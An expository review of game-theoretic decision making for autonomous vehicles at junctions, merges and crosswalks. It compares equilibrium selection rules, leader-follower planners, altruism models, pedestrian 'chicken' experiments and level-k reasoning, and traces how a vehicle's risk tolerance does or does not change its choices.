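Lin and Tian describe a planner that computes a mixed equilibrium to settle the crossing order at uncontrolled junctions. But people at a junction probably don't randomise to keep a stranger indifferent. The AV is also indifferent in the mixed equilibrium, so it gains nothing by going exactly a third of the time rather than always or never. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, object that people usually randomise to influence others. For example, a tax authority that audits at random wants taxpayers to know about it and cares about the audit probability.

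One reply is that the probabilities describe a population, in which a third of drivers always go and the rest always wait. Osborne and Rubinstein respond that you then need to explain what keeps the population in that state. That would be hard to explain if AVs and human drivers were separate populations playing the crossing game. If slightly more than a third of the AVs went, every human would do better by waiting, and then every AV would do better by going.

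Another reply is that drivers act on private information, such as their mood, which looks random to everyone else. Osborne and Rubinstein find it hard to accept that deliberate choices depend on things the players consider irrelevant. Their objection is weaker if the private information slightly changes the payoffs, as being late would. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* offers a related defence, in which players differ in how likely they think their opponent is to have found out their strategy. Nearly every player can then strictly prefer their own action while overall behaviour still approximates the mixed equilibrium.

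The probabilities could also be beliefs, so that each driver picks one action and 1/3 is the probability the other driver assigns to the AV going. This avoids the objection but doesn't help a planner much, since both actions are best responses to the equilibrium beliefs. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, goes further and views game theory as a study of the concepts people use to reason about conflict, rather than an attempt to predict behaviour, which an AV still has to do.

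The experimental evidence is mixed. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, discuss an experiment by Ochs that set one player's payoff for one outcome at 1, 4 or 9. In the mixed equilibrium, that player should choose the action that can earn this payoff half the time, whatever its size, but people chose it more often when the payoff was higher. This suggests that a human driver's own conflict loss would affect how often that driver goes, contrary to the mixed equilibrium.

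Goeree and colleagues' own experiment fits the theory better. Each player had a safe action and a risky one. If the players had been risk-neutral, one side would have chosen the risky action 47% of the time in equilibrium and the other side 53%. They actually chose it 53% and 35% of the time. With the risk aversion that the same people showed in a separate lottery task, the equilibrium is about 58% and 42%, so both sides departed from the risk-neutral equilibrium in the predicted direction. One side took the risky action more often because its opponent was risk-averse. However, these games have no pure equilibria, so the players couldn't settle into a convention about who yields, as drivers can.

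### Risk dominance

If drivers don't use mixed strategies, they need a way to settle on one of the pure equilibria. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which they go first, so they don't both prefer the same one. Under John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's criterion of risk dominance, they multiply the losses that each would suffer by deviating alone from an equilibrium, and choose the equilibrium with the larger product.

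| AV's conflict loss L | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product if the AV goes, 3 × 6 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Product if the AV waits, 3(1 + L) | 6 | 18 | 63 |
| Who goes first | AV | tie | other driver |

Under risk dominance, the more risk-tolerant driver goes first. This is the driver with the higher threshold, which is 3/(4 + L) for the AV and 1/3 for the other driver. A high threshold therefore lets the AV go first, although in the mixed equilibrium it makes the other driver more likely to go.

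Van Damme's definition does not resolve the tie. *Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) selects the mixed equilibrium in a symmetric chicken game. That would be a poor outcome for the middling AV, because 56% of encounters would end in a conflict or a deadlock.

Van Damme describes a model, developed with Carlsson, that gives a reason to expect players to follow risk dominance even if they have never heard of it. In the model, players observe the payoffs with a small error. Some observations are so extreme that one action is clearly best. A player with a slightly less extreme observation has to allow for the chance that the opponent saw an extreme one, and this can be enough to determine that player's choice too. The same reasoning then applies to still less extreme observations. In van Damme's example, applying it from both ends of the range leads every player to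 choose the risk-dominant equilibrium.

Real players do not reliably choose the equilibrium favoured by risk dominance, even when their payoffs also favour it. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports on a game with two pure equilibria in which both criteria favoured the same one, but only half the subjects chose the corresponding strategy.

Under risk dominance, designers also benefit from making their vehicles bolder. Lowering L from 20 to 1 lets the AV go first instead of second, which raises its payoff from 1 to 3. But if both sides lower their L to 1, they are tied again. In the mixed equilibrium, each would then go 60% of the time, both would go in 36% of encounters, and each would average −0.84 if the true loss were 5.

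### Lowest social cost

Another way to select an equilibrium is to minimise social cost, which *How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (2022) defines as the sum of all players' costs. In the crossing game, this means choosing the equilibrium with the higher total payoff. Both pure equilibria have a total payoff of 4 at every L, so risk tolerance doesn't affect the selection. But if a planner uses a weight w on safety instead of a conflict loss, changing w could change which equilibrium it selects.

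Exact ties are less likely in real traffic, where stopping usually has a higher cost for one vehicle than for the other. *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging with Multi-Modal Behavior Understanding* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2023) uses social cost in a planner for merging. The AV chooses a gap and a manoeuvre, the surrounding traffic chooses whether to assert itself or yield, and the planner selects the equilibrium with the lowest total cost. The planner also reduces the traffic's estimated cost for actions it predicts are likely. When it predicts that the traffic will assert itself, this favours equilibria in which the AV gives way.

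At an initial traffic speed of about 10 metres per second, the planner merged in 95% of 200 simulated runs and collided in 5%. A planner that simply chose the lowest-cost trajectory merged in 70% and collided in 30%. The surrounding vehicles followed a fixed model of how drivers react, so the experiment did not test whether two vehicles that each estimate the other's costs would select the same equilibrium.

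### Right of way

Traffic rules can select an equilibrium without reference to anyone's risk tolerance by giving one driver priority. Osborne and Rubinstein's notes describe a correlated equilibrium, in which players base their actions on related signals. A traffic light could provide those signals. If it let each driver go first half the time, both would average a payoff of 2 in the crossing game, and neither would gain by ignoring the light.

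If a designer instead puts right of way into the payoffs, risk tolerance can override it. Suppose the AV lacks priority and loses 0.25 whenever it goes, the penalty Sarkar and colleagues use. Both pure equilibria remain, and the risk-dominance products become 16.5 if the AV goes and 3(1.25 + L) if it waits. The middling AV now waits, but any AV with L below 4.25 still goes first.

*Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (Shu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) converts right of way into a number between −1 and 1, such as −0.05 for a vehicle at a yield sign and 0.05 for one on the main road. A positive number makes the vehicle more assertive by changing its payoffs. The number also sets the acceleration in the solver's initial guess. In two simulations with the same starting positions and speeds, the AV yielded when it had the yield sign and went first when the other vehicle had it. In another comparison,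 a game-theoretic planner without right-of-way rules gave way even though the AV had priority. Because the number affects both the payoffs and the initial guess, it is unclear from these results which of the two determined who went first.

A vehicle's equilibrium behaviour can depend on its position as well as on priority. *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares equilibria at an unsignalised intersection with and without priority for the major road. With priority, minor-road vehicles that were already in or near the conflict region sped up to clear it, while others waited for the major-road vehicles to pass.

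### Initial guesses and mismatched choices

Many planners start from a guess and improve it until no vehicle would gain by changing its own plan, without ever listing the equilibria. *ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2019) computes trajectories for all the vehicles together in this way, treating every player equally. Zhang and colleagues warn that such methods find only a local equilibrium, whose quality may depend heavily on the initial guess. The guess can therefore determine which equilibrium the planner finds, even if the designer never chose a selection rule.

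Risk tolerance can affect which equilibrium a planner reaches from its initial guess. The planner by Distelzweig and colleagues starts from a motion forecast and repeatedly adjusts each vehicle's plan in response to the others. A simpler version for the crossing game could start from a 25% chance that the other driver will go. The tolerant and middling AVs respond by going, the other driver's best response is to wait, and the process stops. The cautious AV responds by waiting, so the other driver goes. All three AVs would go if the initial forecast were 5% and wait if it were 70%.

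Any selection rule can fail if the other vehicle uses a different one. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated two vehicles meeting in a narrow corridor, where one had to pull aside. Both used the same reward function, so they differed only in how they selected an equilibrium. The vehicles succeeded in all 100 runs when they were committed to the same equilibrium and failed in all 100 when they were committed to different ones.

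Qi and colleagues also tested a rule that gave priority to the vehicle closer to the conflict. When both vehicles used it, they succeeded in 76% of runs. They usually agreed on which was closer, but noise and delay could make them disagree when the distances were similar. Risk dominance would probably have the same weakness when two drivers had similar conflict losses.

Their own method leaves the choice open until the vehicles meet. Each vehicle keeps an "opinion" about which role to take and updates it from the other's movement. A neutral opinion is unstable, so a small difference between the vehicles grows until they settle into opposite roles. The method succeeded in all 100 runs against every type of opponent, including another vehicle using the same method. It works only if the other vehicle will take its role in one of the equilibria, and the guarantee covers only two vehicles choosing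 between two options.

### Repeated decisions

An encounter usually lasts several seconds, and both drivers can revise their decisions during it, so a strategy is a plan for every situation that might arise, including those the driver doesn't expect. Some Nash equilibria depend on empty threats. Suppose the other driver plans to go even if the AV is already in the conflict point. If the AV expects this, it waits, and neither can gain by changing plans. But if the AV did enter first, the other driver would get −5 by carrying out the plan and 1 by dropping it.

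A subgame is the part of a game that remains from a given point onwards. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches, which rules out empty threats. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own strategy. A subgame perfect ε-Nash equilibrium, which Sarkar and colleagues use in their taxonomy simulation, meets this looser condition in every subgame. The looser condition suits planners because they often compare a limited sample of trajectories and so may miss the exact best response.

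It also makes risk tolerance matter again. A driver who carries out the threat to go loses 1 + L compared with waiting. If ε is 2, the threat survives when that driver's L is 1, but not when it is 5 or 20. At the same ε, if both drivers have an L of 1, even a conflict counts as an equilibrium, because each could gain only 2 by backing out. A deadlock doesn't, because each could gain 3 by going. To rule out conflicts, a designer has to keep ε below 1 + L for at least one driver.

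## How risk tolerance acts when one side moves first

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to an action, and the other, the follower, sees it and makes a best response. The leader anticipates this response and picks the action that gives it the best outcome. Commitment means that the leader can't change the action afterwards, or at least that the follower is sure it won't. A driver who has already pulled out is committed because everyone can see that the driver can't back down, but if a driver only threatens to go whatever the AV does, the threat isn't credible because the driver can still back down.

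### The crossing game with a leader

Suppose the AV leads. If it goes, the other driver gets 1 by waiting and −5 by going, so that driver waits and the AV gets 3. If the AV waits, the other driver goes and the AV gets 1. The AV therefore goes. L does not affect this choice, because a follower who responds correctly always avoids a conflict. The tolerant, middling and cautious AVs all go.

If the other driver moves first, that driver goes for the same reason. The AV then gets 1 if it waits and −L if it goes, so it waits whether L is 1, 5 or 20.

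These two outcomes are the game's pure Nash equilibria, so assigning the roles selects one of them. Risk dominance also selects one, but it accounts for risk tolerance and would make the cautious AV go second. The same AV goes first if a designer makes it the leader. In a planner that assigns the roles, raising L from 1 to 20 to make the vehicle gentler could therefore change nothing.

### A follower who might not yield

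The result depends on the follower being certain to yield. A real driver might be looking at a phone, be too close to stop, or think the AV should wait. Suppose the follower fails to yield with probability e. Going is then worth 3(1 − e) − Le to the AV, while waiting is still worth 1, so the AV goes only if e is below 2/(3 + L).

| AV's conflict loss L | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV leads, follower certain to yield | Go | Go | Go |
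| AV leads, e = 10% | Go | Go | Wait |
| Highest e at which a leading AV goes | 50% | 25% | 8.7% |
| AV follows a committed leader | Wait | Wait | Wait |

Even a small doubt makes risk tolerance matter again. When e is 10%, the middling AV faces the same gamble used earlier to compare risk measures, so it would decline to lead if it judged the gamble by conditional value at risk with an α of 0.2.

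The limits on e are lower than the 60%, 33% and 12.5% that applied when neither side could see the other's choice. A leader that waits can count on the other driver to go, so waiting has a guaranteed payoff of 1.

A following AV may also doubt whether the leader is committed. It must then forecast the leader's action again, and the same thresholds apply as when neither side could see the other's choice.

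### Planners that lead

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that uses its influence on human drivers. They estimated a reward function for the human by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. The planner assumes that the human will respond to the AV's plan in whatever way maximises that reward, and chooses the AV's plan accordingly. In their comparison, a planner that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind the human, while theirs merges ahead on the assumption that the human will brake.

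*A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy* (2020) explains that this line of work simplified a continuous two-player game into a leader-follower game in discrete time steps, with the AV acting first. One advantage is that designers can choose the AV's reward function to influence the people around it.

A leader can commit to letting the other driver cross first. At an intersection, the planner by Sadigh and colleagues sometimes backed up slightly to get the human to proceed, which in the crossing game would be a commitment to wait. A leader would choose this only if it was unsure that the other driver would yield, or if it weighted the other driver's payoff more heavily than its own.

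In an open-loop Stackelberg game, the leader commits to an entire trajectory. Fisac and colleagues object that a human can respond to the AV's whole plan only by observing it or predicting it exactly, which is unrealistic more than a moment ahead. Their strategic planner uses a feedback Stackelberg game, in which the AV leads for only one half-second step at a time. The AV picks an action, the human sees it and responds, and both then reconsider. In a simulated overtaking scenario, the AV first moved up close behind the human's car to try to get the human to change lanes. If the human stayed in the lane, the AV changed lanes itself.

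They also tested a short-range planner that assumes the human will adapt to the AV's path. In a difficult highway merge, the AV started behind the human in the next lane. Without this assumption, it overtook the human and merged in front, but with it, the AV tried to merge before it had passed, and the cars collided. Another version planned two seconds ahead. At every step it predicted that the human, who was driving at a constant 24 metres per second, would accelerate out of its way, and it ended up braking abruptly. These were single scenarios with a simulated human, so they show how such a planner can fail, but not how often.

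The human in their strategic game chooses by a quantal response, whose precision represents how confident the AV is in its model of the human. At a precision of 1 the AV overtook, and at values below 0.3 it stayed behind. The crossing game shows the same effect when the follower chooses by a quantal response to the AV's action. Moving first, the tolerant AV goes at any precision, the middling AV goes if the precision is at least about 0.14, and the cautious AV goes if it is at least about 0.37. A designer can therefore make a leading AV more cautious without changing its risk tolerance, by lowering its confidence in its model of the human.

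Le Cleac'h and colleagues describe a failure in which L would have no effect. If the planner treats collision avoidance as a hard constraint and each vehicle's cost depends only on its own movement, the leader in an open-loop Stackelberg game can ignore the constraint and leave the follower to satisfy it. In their illustration, a slow car cuts in front of a fast one because the slow car is the leader. They call this overly aggressive for the leader or overly passive for the follower, so the same planner can be too bold or too timid depending only on its role. They saw more natural behaviour from Nash equilibria when planning whole trajectories.

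### When both sides lead, or neither does

An AV that computes a Stackelberg equilibrium has to take the role of leader or follower, and the other road user may take the same one. *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk, 2020) calls this "conflict", whether both sides then go or both wait. "Role mismatch" is a clearer term here.

In an example from Geary and colleagues, Car 1 has to change lanes because of a parked fire truck, and Car 2 is alongside. Car 1 can merge ahead or behind, and Car 2 can continue or yield. Each car's goal is to be in front. The researchers simulated all four combinations of assumed roles, moving the starting positions by up to one and a half car lengths. They recorded how long both cars took to finish, and scored a collision or a standstill as the maximum of 10 seconds.

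| Assumed roles | What the cars attempt | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Both treat Car 2 as leader | Car 1 merges behind | 4.87 s |
| Both treat Car 1 as leader | Car 1 merges ahead | 6.25 s |
| Each treats itself as leader | Car 1 merges ahead, Car 2 continues | 9.89 s |
| Each treats the other as leader | Car 1 merges behind, Car 2 yields | 10.0 s |

Nearly every run failed when the cars' roles were mismatched. Even when the cars agreed on their roles, Car 1 could still hit Car 2 by trying to merge ahead after starting behind.

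Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, ran a similar comparison at an intersection with one-tenth-scale cars. When one car led and the other followed, the leader crossed and the follower yielded. Two leaders collided, and two followers both stopped. Two cars using a Nash planner from symmetric starting positions also stopped and did not restart. Assigning roles avoids this deadlock when both cars use the same assignment.

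In simulation, one of the two leaders gave way, and Kataria and colleagues count that run as safely resolved. But they also report that the cars' centres came within 2.3 centimetres of each other, which is hardly possible without a collision. They attribute the different result on the physical cars to noisy estimates of position and speed.

Their leader yielded when the other car kept a constant speed and ignored it, because the predicted collision cost was high. The weight on that cost acts much like L. Risk tolerance can therefore matter even when the leader has no doubt about the follower's intentions, because a car that is close and moving fast may be unable to yield. The role still made a difference later in the encounter. When the other car approached fast and then braked, the leader went ahead, while the follower and the Nash planner stayed where they were.

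### Altruism as a way to settle the roles

Geary and colleagues propose to reduce role mismatches by making the vehicles altruistic. Each vehicle has an altruism coefficient α between 0 and 1 and rates an outcome as

(1 − α) × own payoff + α × other's payoff

In the crossing game, an AV with this rating prefers to go first if α is below 0.5 and second if it is above. The two vehicles agree on an order if one has a coefficient above 0.5 and the other below. If both coefficients are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, both vehicles try to go first in 25% of encounters and both yield in another 25%. Geary and colleagues call this combined 50% the Area of Conflict. Without altruism it is 100%, because both vehicles always prefer to go first.

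L does not affect these percentages because they come from comparing the two outcomes in which only one vehicle goes. Risk-tolerant vehicles would disagree about the order as often as cautious ones, though cautious vehicles would give the resulting conflicts more weight.

Their preferred method, augmented altruism, also takes account of the other side's coefficient. An altruistic driver has less reason to give way to someone who would be happy to give way in return. The rating becomes

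[(1 − α) × own payoff + α(1 − β) × other's payoff] / (1 − αβ)

where β is the other side's coefficient. This reduces the Area of Conflict from 50% to about 39%.

In the 39% of encounters that still end in a mismatch, both sides try to go first, because under this formula they never both defer. This dangerous kind of mismatch has risen from 25% of encounters, while the harmless kind has disappeared. In the crossing game, with a conflict loss of 5 on each side, the average payoff falls from −0.25 under ordinary altruism to about −0.70 under augmented altruism. Augmented altruism does better only if the conflict loss is below about 1.7. Counting mismatches is a poor way to compare methods when one kind causes a delay of a few seconds and the other can cause a crash.

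The method also assumes that each vehicle knows the other's payoffs and coefficient, which an AV would have to estimate for a human driver.

To see whether people behave this way, Geary and colleagues collected more than 1,400 trajectories from 11 participants. Each participant used arrow keys to drive a simulated car that started beside an automated one at 5 metres per second. In one experiment the participant had to change lanes within 100 metres, and in another the automated car did. Before each run, the researchers asked the participant to drive either considerately or as if in a rush. The automated car was aggressive or passive at random, and the participant didn't know which.

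Participants driving considerately let the automated car go first. Participants in a rush went ahead of a passive car, and when both tried to go first, they crashed. The researchers take this as evidence that altruism describes human driving better than an ordinary Stackelberg game. But they had told participants how considerate to be, so the experiment mainly shows that people can follow that instruction. A crash in a keyboard simulator also has little consequence for the driver.

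In a final, more informative experiment, the researchers told participants that the automated car would now be more or less aggressive, or more or less passive, than their own earlier driving. The car actually drove in the same passive way every time. Participants merged behind it when they believed it was more aggressive than they were and ahead of it when they believed it was less aggressive. Augmented altruism predicts this, but so does the crossing game without any altruism, because a driver who thinks the other car is likely to go has a good reason to wait. The experiment does show that even a false belief about the other driver's character can decide who leads.

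### Why a cautious vehicle may always follow

*Who Plays First?* (2024) finds the order of play that is best for the group in fleets of robots that have an outside regulator, as in air traffic control or a warehouse. It also cites planners that watch another player and infer whether that player is leading. On a public road, no regulator decides who moves first, and a pedestrian at a crosswalk may have made up their mind about an AV before it arrives.

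Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to analyse this encounter. The author's own summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), starts from the observation that pedestrians usually yield to cars today, even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted and the pedestrian has far more to lose. The argument that AVs will reverse this can be put as four premises:

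1. A pedestrian would rather cross now than wait.
2. An AV with enough distance to brake always stops for a person in its path.
3. Pedestrians know this.
4. Only the fear of being hit keeps pedestrians from stepping out.

If all four are true, a pedestrian can commit to crossing by stepping into the road, and the AV's best response is to stop. The same happens with each pedestrian after that, so the AV is always the follower. According to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, the pedestrian in the author's model yields to a conventional car but goes ahead of a self-driving one.

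Even a cautious pedestrian will cross if the car is likely enough to stop. In the crossing game, a pedestrian with a conflict loss of 1,000 goes if the chance that the car will go is below about 0.3%. This pedestrian stays on the kerb when a human driver fails to stop one time in a hundred, but crosses when an autonomous vehicle fails to stop one time in a thousand.

When the AV moves first, its choice is fixed, so the pedestrian can take advantage of it. The opposite happens in the mixed equilibrium, where a more cautious AV makes the other side wait more often.

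Lowering L wouldn't necessarily help, because pedestrians respond to what they expect the vehicle to do. If they all expect it to stop, the chance e that they fail to yield is close to 100%, above the limit even for the tolerant AV. A bolder AV would also have to stop, at least until pedestrians learned that it was different. Millard-Ball notes that preferring a crash to losing is a good way to win. In the crossing game, that preference means an L below −1, which no AV designer could defend.

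*Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) describes trials of an automated minibus on commuter routes in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Once local people had learned that the minibus stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and other vehicles regularly pushed in front of it, and some pedestrians did so for fun. This supports the premise that people learn how an automated vehicle behaves, and it suggests that some of them step out for reasons unrelated to crossing.

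### Objections to the argument

The premise that pedestrians wait because they fear being hit is the easiest to question. They may also stay on the kerb because the law tells them to, and Millard-Ball suggests that cities could enforce jaywalking rules more strictly, remove crosswalks or put up fences. But to replace the fear of being hit, cities would have to enforce the law much more often than they do now. Where pedestrians already have the right of way, the law would not help the AV, and some of what looks like exploitation would be people using a priority that drivers currently deny them.

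Courtesy could also restrain people. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) found that a term for courtesy helps explain human driving in recorded trajectories. But that evidence comes from drivers interacting with other drivers, and people may feel less obliged to be polite to an empty car. A few discourteous pedestrians are also enough to stop a vehicle on a busy street, even if many others let it pass.

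Uncertainty is a stronger objection while most cars have human drivers. If pedestrians can't tell which cars are automated, even a small share of human drivers who wouldn't stop deters them from crossing. With a conflict loss of 1,000, the pedestrian waits if 1% of approaching cars would fail to stop, even if the other 99% are perfectly cautious AVs. The deterrent would then disappear late in the transition to AVs, and fairly suddenly. But pedestrians who can recognise an AV can take advantage of its caution before then, and the people in La Rochelle evidently recognised the minibus. In simulations described in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, inconsistent behaviour between human-driven and automated cars could also lead to more crashes.

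The premise that AVs always stop applies only when there is room to brake. A fast car on an open road can't stop for someone who steps out just in front of it, so the car still leads there. The argument is about slow traffic in dense streets, where Millard-Ball expects AVs to lose time. It is also unclear how bad this outcome would be, since Millard-Ball presents streets designed around pedestrians as an opportunity for planners, and an AV that is always the follower at least avoids collisions.

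### Sequential chicken

In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018) instead propose that the AV stop being perfectly predictable. In their model, sequential chicken, neither side has a role at the start. Two road users approach an intersection along a line of squares, and on each turn both choose at the same time to move one square or two. If they reach the intersection together, both incur a crash penalty. Otherwise, each incurs a penalty for its journey time. Neither can swerve or stop completely, and each can signal only through its movement.

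The solution works backwards from the intersection, treating each turn as a small game like the crossing game and using the value of later positions as its payoffs. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) explains that each side yields with a low probability while the two are far apart, and that the probability rises towards one half as they get closer. This is because on the last turns before the intersection, the two sides crash if they choose the same speed, whether fast or slow. Once one side slows down and the other doesn't, the faster one is the leader for the rest of the encounter.

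Fox and colleagues conclude that when the two sides can signal only through their positions, the best behaviour for both must include some chance that neither yields in time and they collide. If one side posed no such threat, the other would push in every time. The chance can be very small, but it would be hard to explain to a regulator or a court why a vehicle was designed to accept it.

A milder penalty could replace the collision. Soni and Fox suggest that an AV could deter pedestrians by entering their personal space, since people dislike having a vehicle very close to them. This would happen more often than a crash but be much less serious. Camara and colleagues mention horns and water jets.

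The crash penalty, measured in seconds of delay, corresponds to L in this model. The basic model gives both sides the same penalty. Soni and Fox state that when a strong agent such as a car meets a weaker one, the car becomes less likely to yield and the pedestrian's probability of yielding stays the same. The reverse happens in the crossing game's mixed equilibrium, where only the other side's behaviour changes. Anyone using these models to predict the effect of an AV's risk tolerance would need to check whose behaviour changes in their version.

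### Tests on people

Camara and colleagues first tried the model as a board game with eight pairs of players. Each player started ten squares from the intersection and secretly chose a card marked 1 or 2 on every turn. In three games, the researchers asked the players to imagine commuting to work. In three more, the first to cross won two chocolates and the second won one, but neither won any if they collided. Players collided more often in the games with chocolate. In both versions, they seemed to care more about saving time than avoiding a crash. That would be absurd on a real road, but it is reasonable in a game where the worst outcome is getting no chocolate.

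Later experiments had people walk towards each other or cross in front of vehicles in virtual reality. According to Soni and Fox, the model could fit the behaviour in all these experiments, but always with a lower crash penalty than you would expect in real life.

Soni and Fox then ran the first test with a real AV. Twenty-seven pedestrians each made 20 crossings in front of a small vehicle that played sequential chicken with a crash penalty of 100 seconds. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them by a similar factor. A person on board could cut the power at any moment.

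As the pedestrians approached, the cumulative probability that they had yielded rose from near zero at 4 metres to almost one, close to the shape the model predicts. The fit was worse within the last metre, where the model predicts that pedestrians yield about half the time, but nearly all of the real ones did. Few pedestrians got that far without having already yielded.

The crash penalty that best fitted the pedestrians' behaviour was only 3 seconds. This is not a measure of their real risk tolerance, because the vehicle was moving well below walking pace with someone on board to stop it, and the penalty may partly reflect the discomfort of being close to it. The safety operator had to stop the vehicle three times. Each time, the pedestrian said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator, as Millard-Ball expects people to test AVs, and would otherwise have been less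 aggressive.

Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested situations and the vehicle in 43%. The experimenter kept the contests even by moving the vehicle's starting point closer after each loss and further away after each win, so these figures don't show that the threat worked. The experiment also had no vehicle that always yielded, so it doesn't show how much time an AV would save by sometimes refusing to yield.

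## Best-case, worst-case and level-k reasoning

To find a Nash or Stackelberg equilibrium, an AV has to work out what the other driver would do, given that driver's payoffs. Drivers can also decide knowing only their own payoffs. Under maxmax, an agent chooses the action with the best possible outcome, and under maxmin, it chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Level-k reasoning adds a step, in which an agent responds to another agent that it assumes is following a simple rule of this kind.

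### Maxmax and maxmin

In the crossing game, the best payoff is 3 from going and 1 from waiting, so a maxmax AV goes. The worst payoff is −L from going and 0 from waiting, so a maxmin AV waits. These choices are the same for the tolerant, middling and cautious AVs. If both drivers use maxmax, they both go, and if both use maxmin, they deadlock.

L makes no difference because it changes only the payoff of a conflict. Maxmax does not use that payoff, and under maxmin it is already the worst one at any L above zero. A weight on safety changes every payoff, so it can affect both rules. In the earlier right-turn example, suppose turning makes the same progress whether the oncoming car speeds up or slows down. A maxmax driver then turns if the weight on safety is below 0.6, and a maxmin driver turns if it is below about 0.39.

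An agent can also respond to L without using probabilities. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose greatest possible regret is smallest. If the AV goes, its greatest possible regret is 1 + L, which occurs when the other driver also goes and the AV would have done better to wait. If it waits, its greatest possible regret is 3. It therefore goes if L is below 2, so the tolerant AV goes and the other two wait.

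*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) combines maxmin with assigned roles. The follower chooses its maxmin action, and the leader chooses its best response to that action. In the crossing game, the follower would wait and the leader would go for every value of L. If no vehicle clearly leads, they all act as followers and stop, so the planner makes stopped vehicles edge forward at random. In one simulation, eight vehicles reached a symmetrical junction together and stopped. One then edged forward, which made it the leader, and the others crossed after it.

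### Optimism or risk tolerance?

Wright and Leyton-Brown note that maxmax and maxmin match the player types that earlier experimenters called Optimistic and Pessimistic. You could also call these rules extreme risk tolerance and extreme risk aversion, since they match the extremes of the entropic risk measure.

But a maxmax AV would go even if L were a million, so its choice is hard to describe as accepting danger in exchange for progress. It acts as if the other driver will wait if it goes and go if it waits. A Stackelberg leader expects the same, but with reason, because the follower can see what the leader has done. A maxmin AV acts as if the other driver will always do whatever is worse for the AV. "Optimism" and "pessimism" describe these attitudes better, because they concern what the other driver will do rather than how bad a conflict would be.

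A designer cannot make a maxmax AV more careful by raising L, or get a maxmin AV moving by lowering L to any value above zero.

### Level-0, level-1 and level-2

In level-k reasoning, a level-0 agent acts without working out what others will do. A level-1 agent assumes that everyone else is level-0 and chooses its best response. A level-2 agent assumes that everyone else is level-1, and so on. In the related cognitive hierarchy model, a level-2 agent expects a mixture of level-0 and level-1 agents.

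Most laboratory research assumes that a level-0 player picks an action at random, with equal probability. In the crossing game, such a driver goes half the time. Going is then worth 1.5 − 0.5L to a level-1 AV, and waiting is worth 0.5. The tolerant AV goes, while the middling and cautious AVs wait. The AV's risk tolerance therefore directly affects its own choice, as intuition suggests, which is not the case in the mixed equilibrium.

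This is the same comparison a prediction-only planner makes when p is 50%. A level-1 AV takes the other driver's behaviour as given, so, like a planner that forecasts first, it does not account for how that driver would respond to its own actions. The two planners differ only in where the forecast comes from.

A level-2 AV expects the other driver to reason at level 1. With a conflict loss of 5, that driver waits, so the AV goes at every L. If the other driver's conflict loss were 1, that driver would go and the AV would wait. The level-2 AV's choice therefore depends on the other driver's risk tolerance rather than its own. At level 3, the AV's own risk tolerance matters again, because the AV responds to a driver who responds to the choice they expect the AV to make at level 1.

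### Quantal response

These agents never make mistakes. To allow for mistakes, many models replace the best response with the quantal response introduced earlier, which makes costlier mistakes less likely. In its usual logit form, the probability of going is

exp(λ × value of going) / [exp(λ × value of going) + exp(λ × value of waiting)]

where λ is the precision. Its value depends on the units of the payoffs, so Wright and Leyton-Brown converted the payoffs from ten experiments into cents before fitting one.

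Against a level-0 driver who goes half the time, a level-1 AV with a precision of 1 goes with these probabilities:

| AV's conflict loss L | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of going minus value of waiting | 0.5 | −1.5 | −9 |
| Probability of going | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.0001 |

Noise also affects a level-2 AV that allows for it. If the other driver is level-1 with a precision of 1, that driver goes 18% of the time instead of never. This exceeds the cautious AV's threshold of 12.5%, so it now waits, while the other two AVs still go.

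Sarkar and Czarnecki add the same kind of noise to maxmax and maxmin by applying the logit formula to each action's best or worst payoff. At a precision of 1, a noisy maxmax AV would go about 88% of the time at every L. A noisy maxmin AV would go about 27% of the time when L is 1 and less than 1% of the time when L is 5. L still doesn't affect which action a maxmin AV prefers, but it affects how often the AV chooses that action.

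### How the level-0 assumption can override risk tolerance

Sarkar and Czarnecki consider it unrealistic for a driver to choose at random, so their level-0 drivers use maxmax or maxmin, which changes what higher-level drivers do. The table assumes that nobody makes mistakes and that the other driver's conflict loss is 5.

| Assumed level-0 driver | Level-1 AV, L = 1 | Level-1 AV, L = 5 | Level-1 AV, L = 20 | Level-2 AV, any of these L |
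|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes half the time | Go | Wait | Wait | Go |
| Always goes (maxmax) | Wait | Wait | Wait | Go |
| Always waits (maxmin) | Go | Go | Go | Wait |

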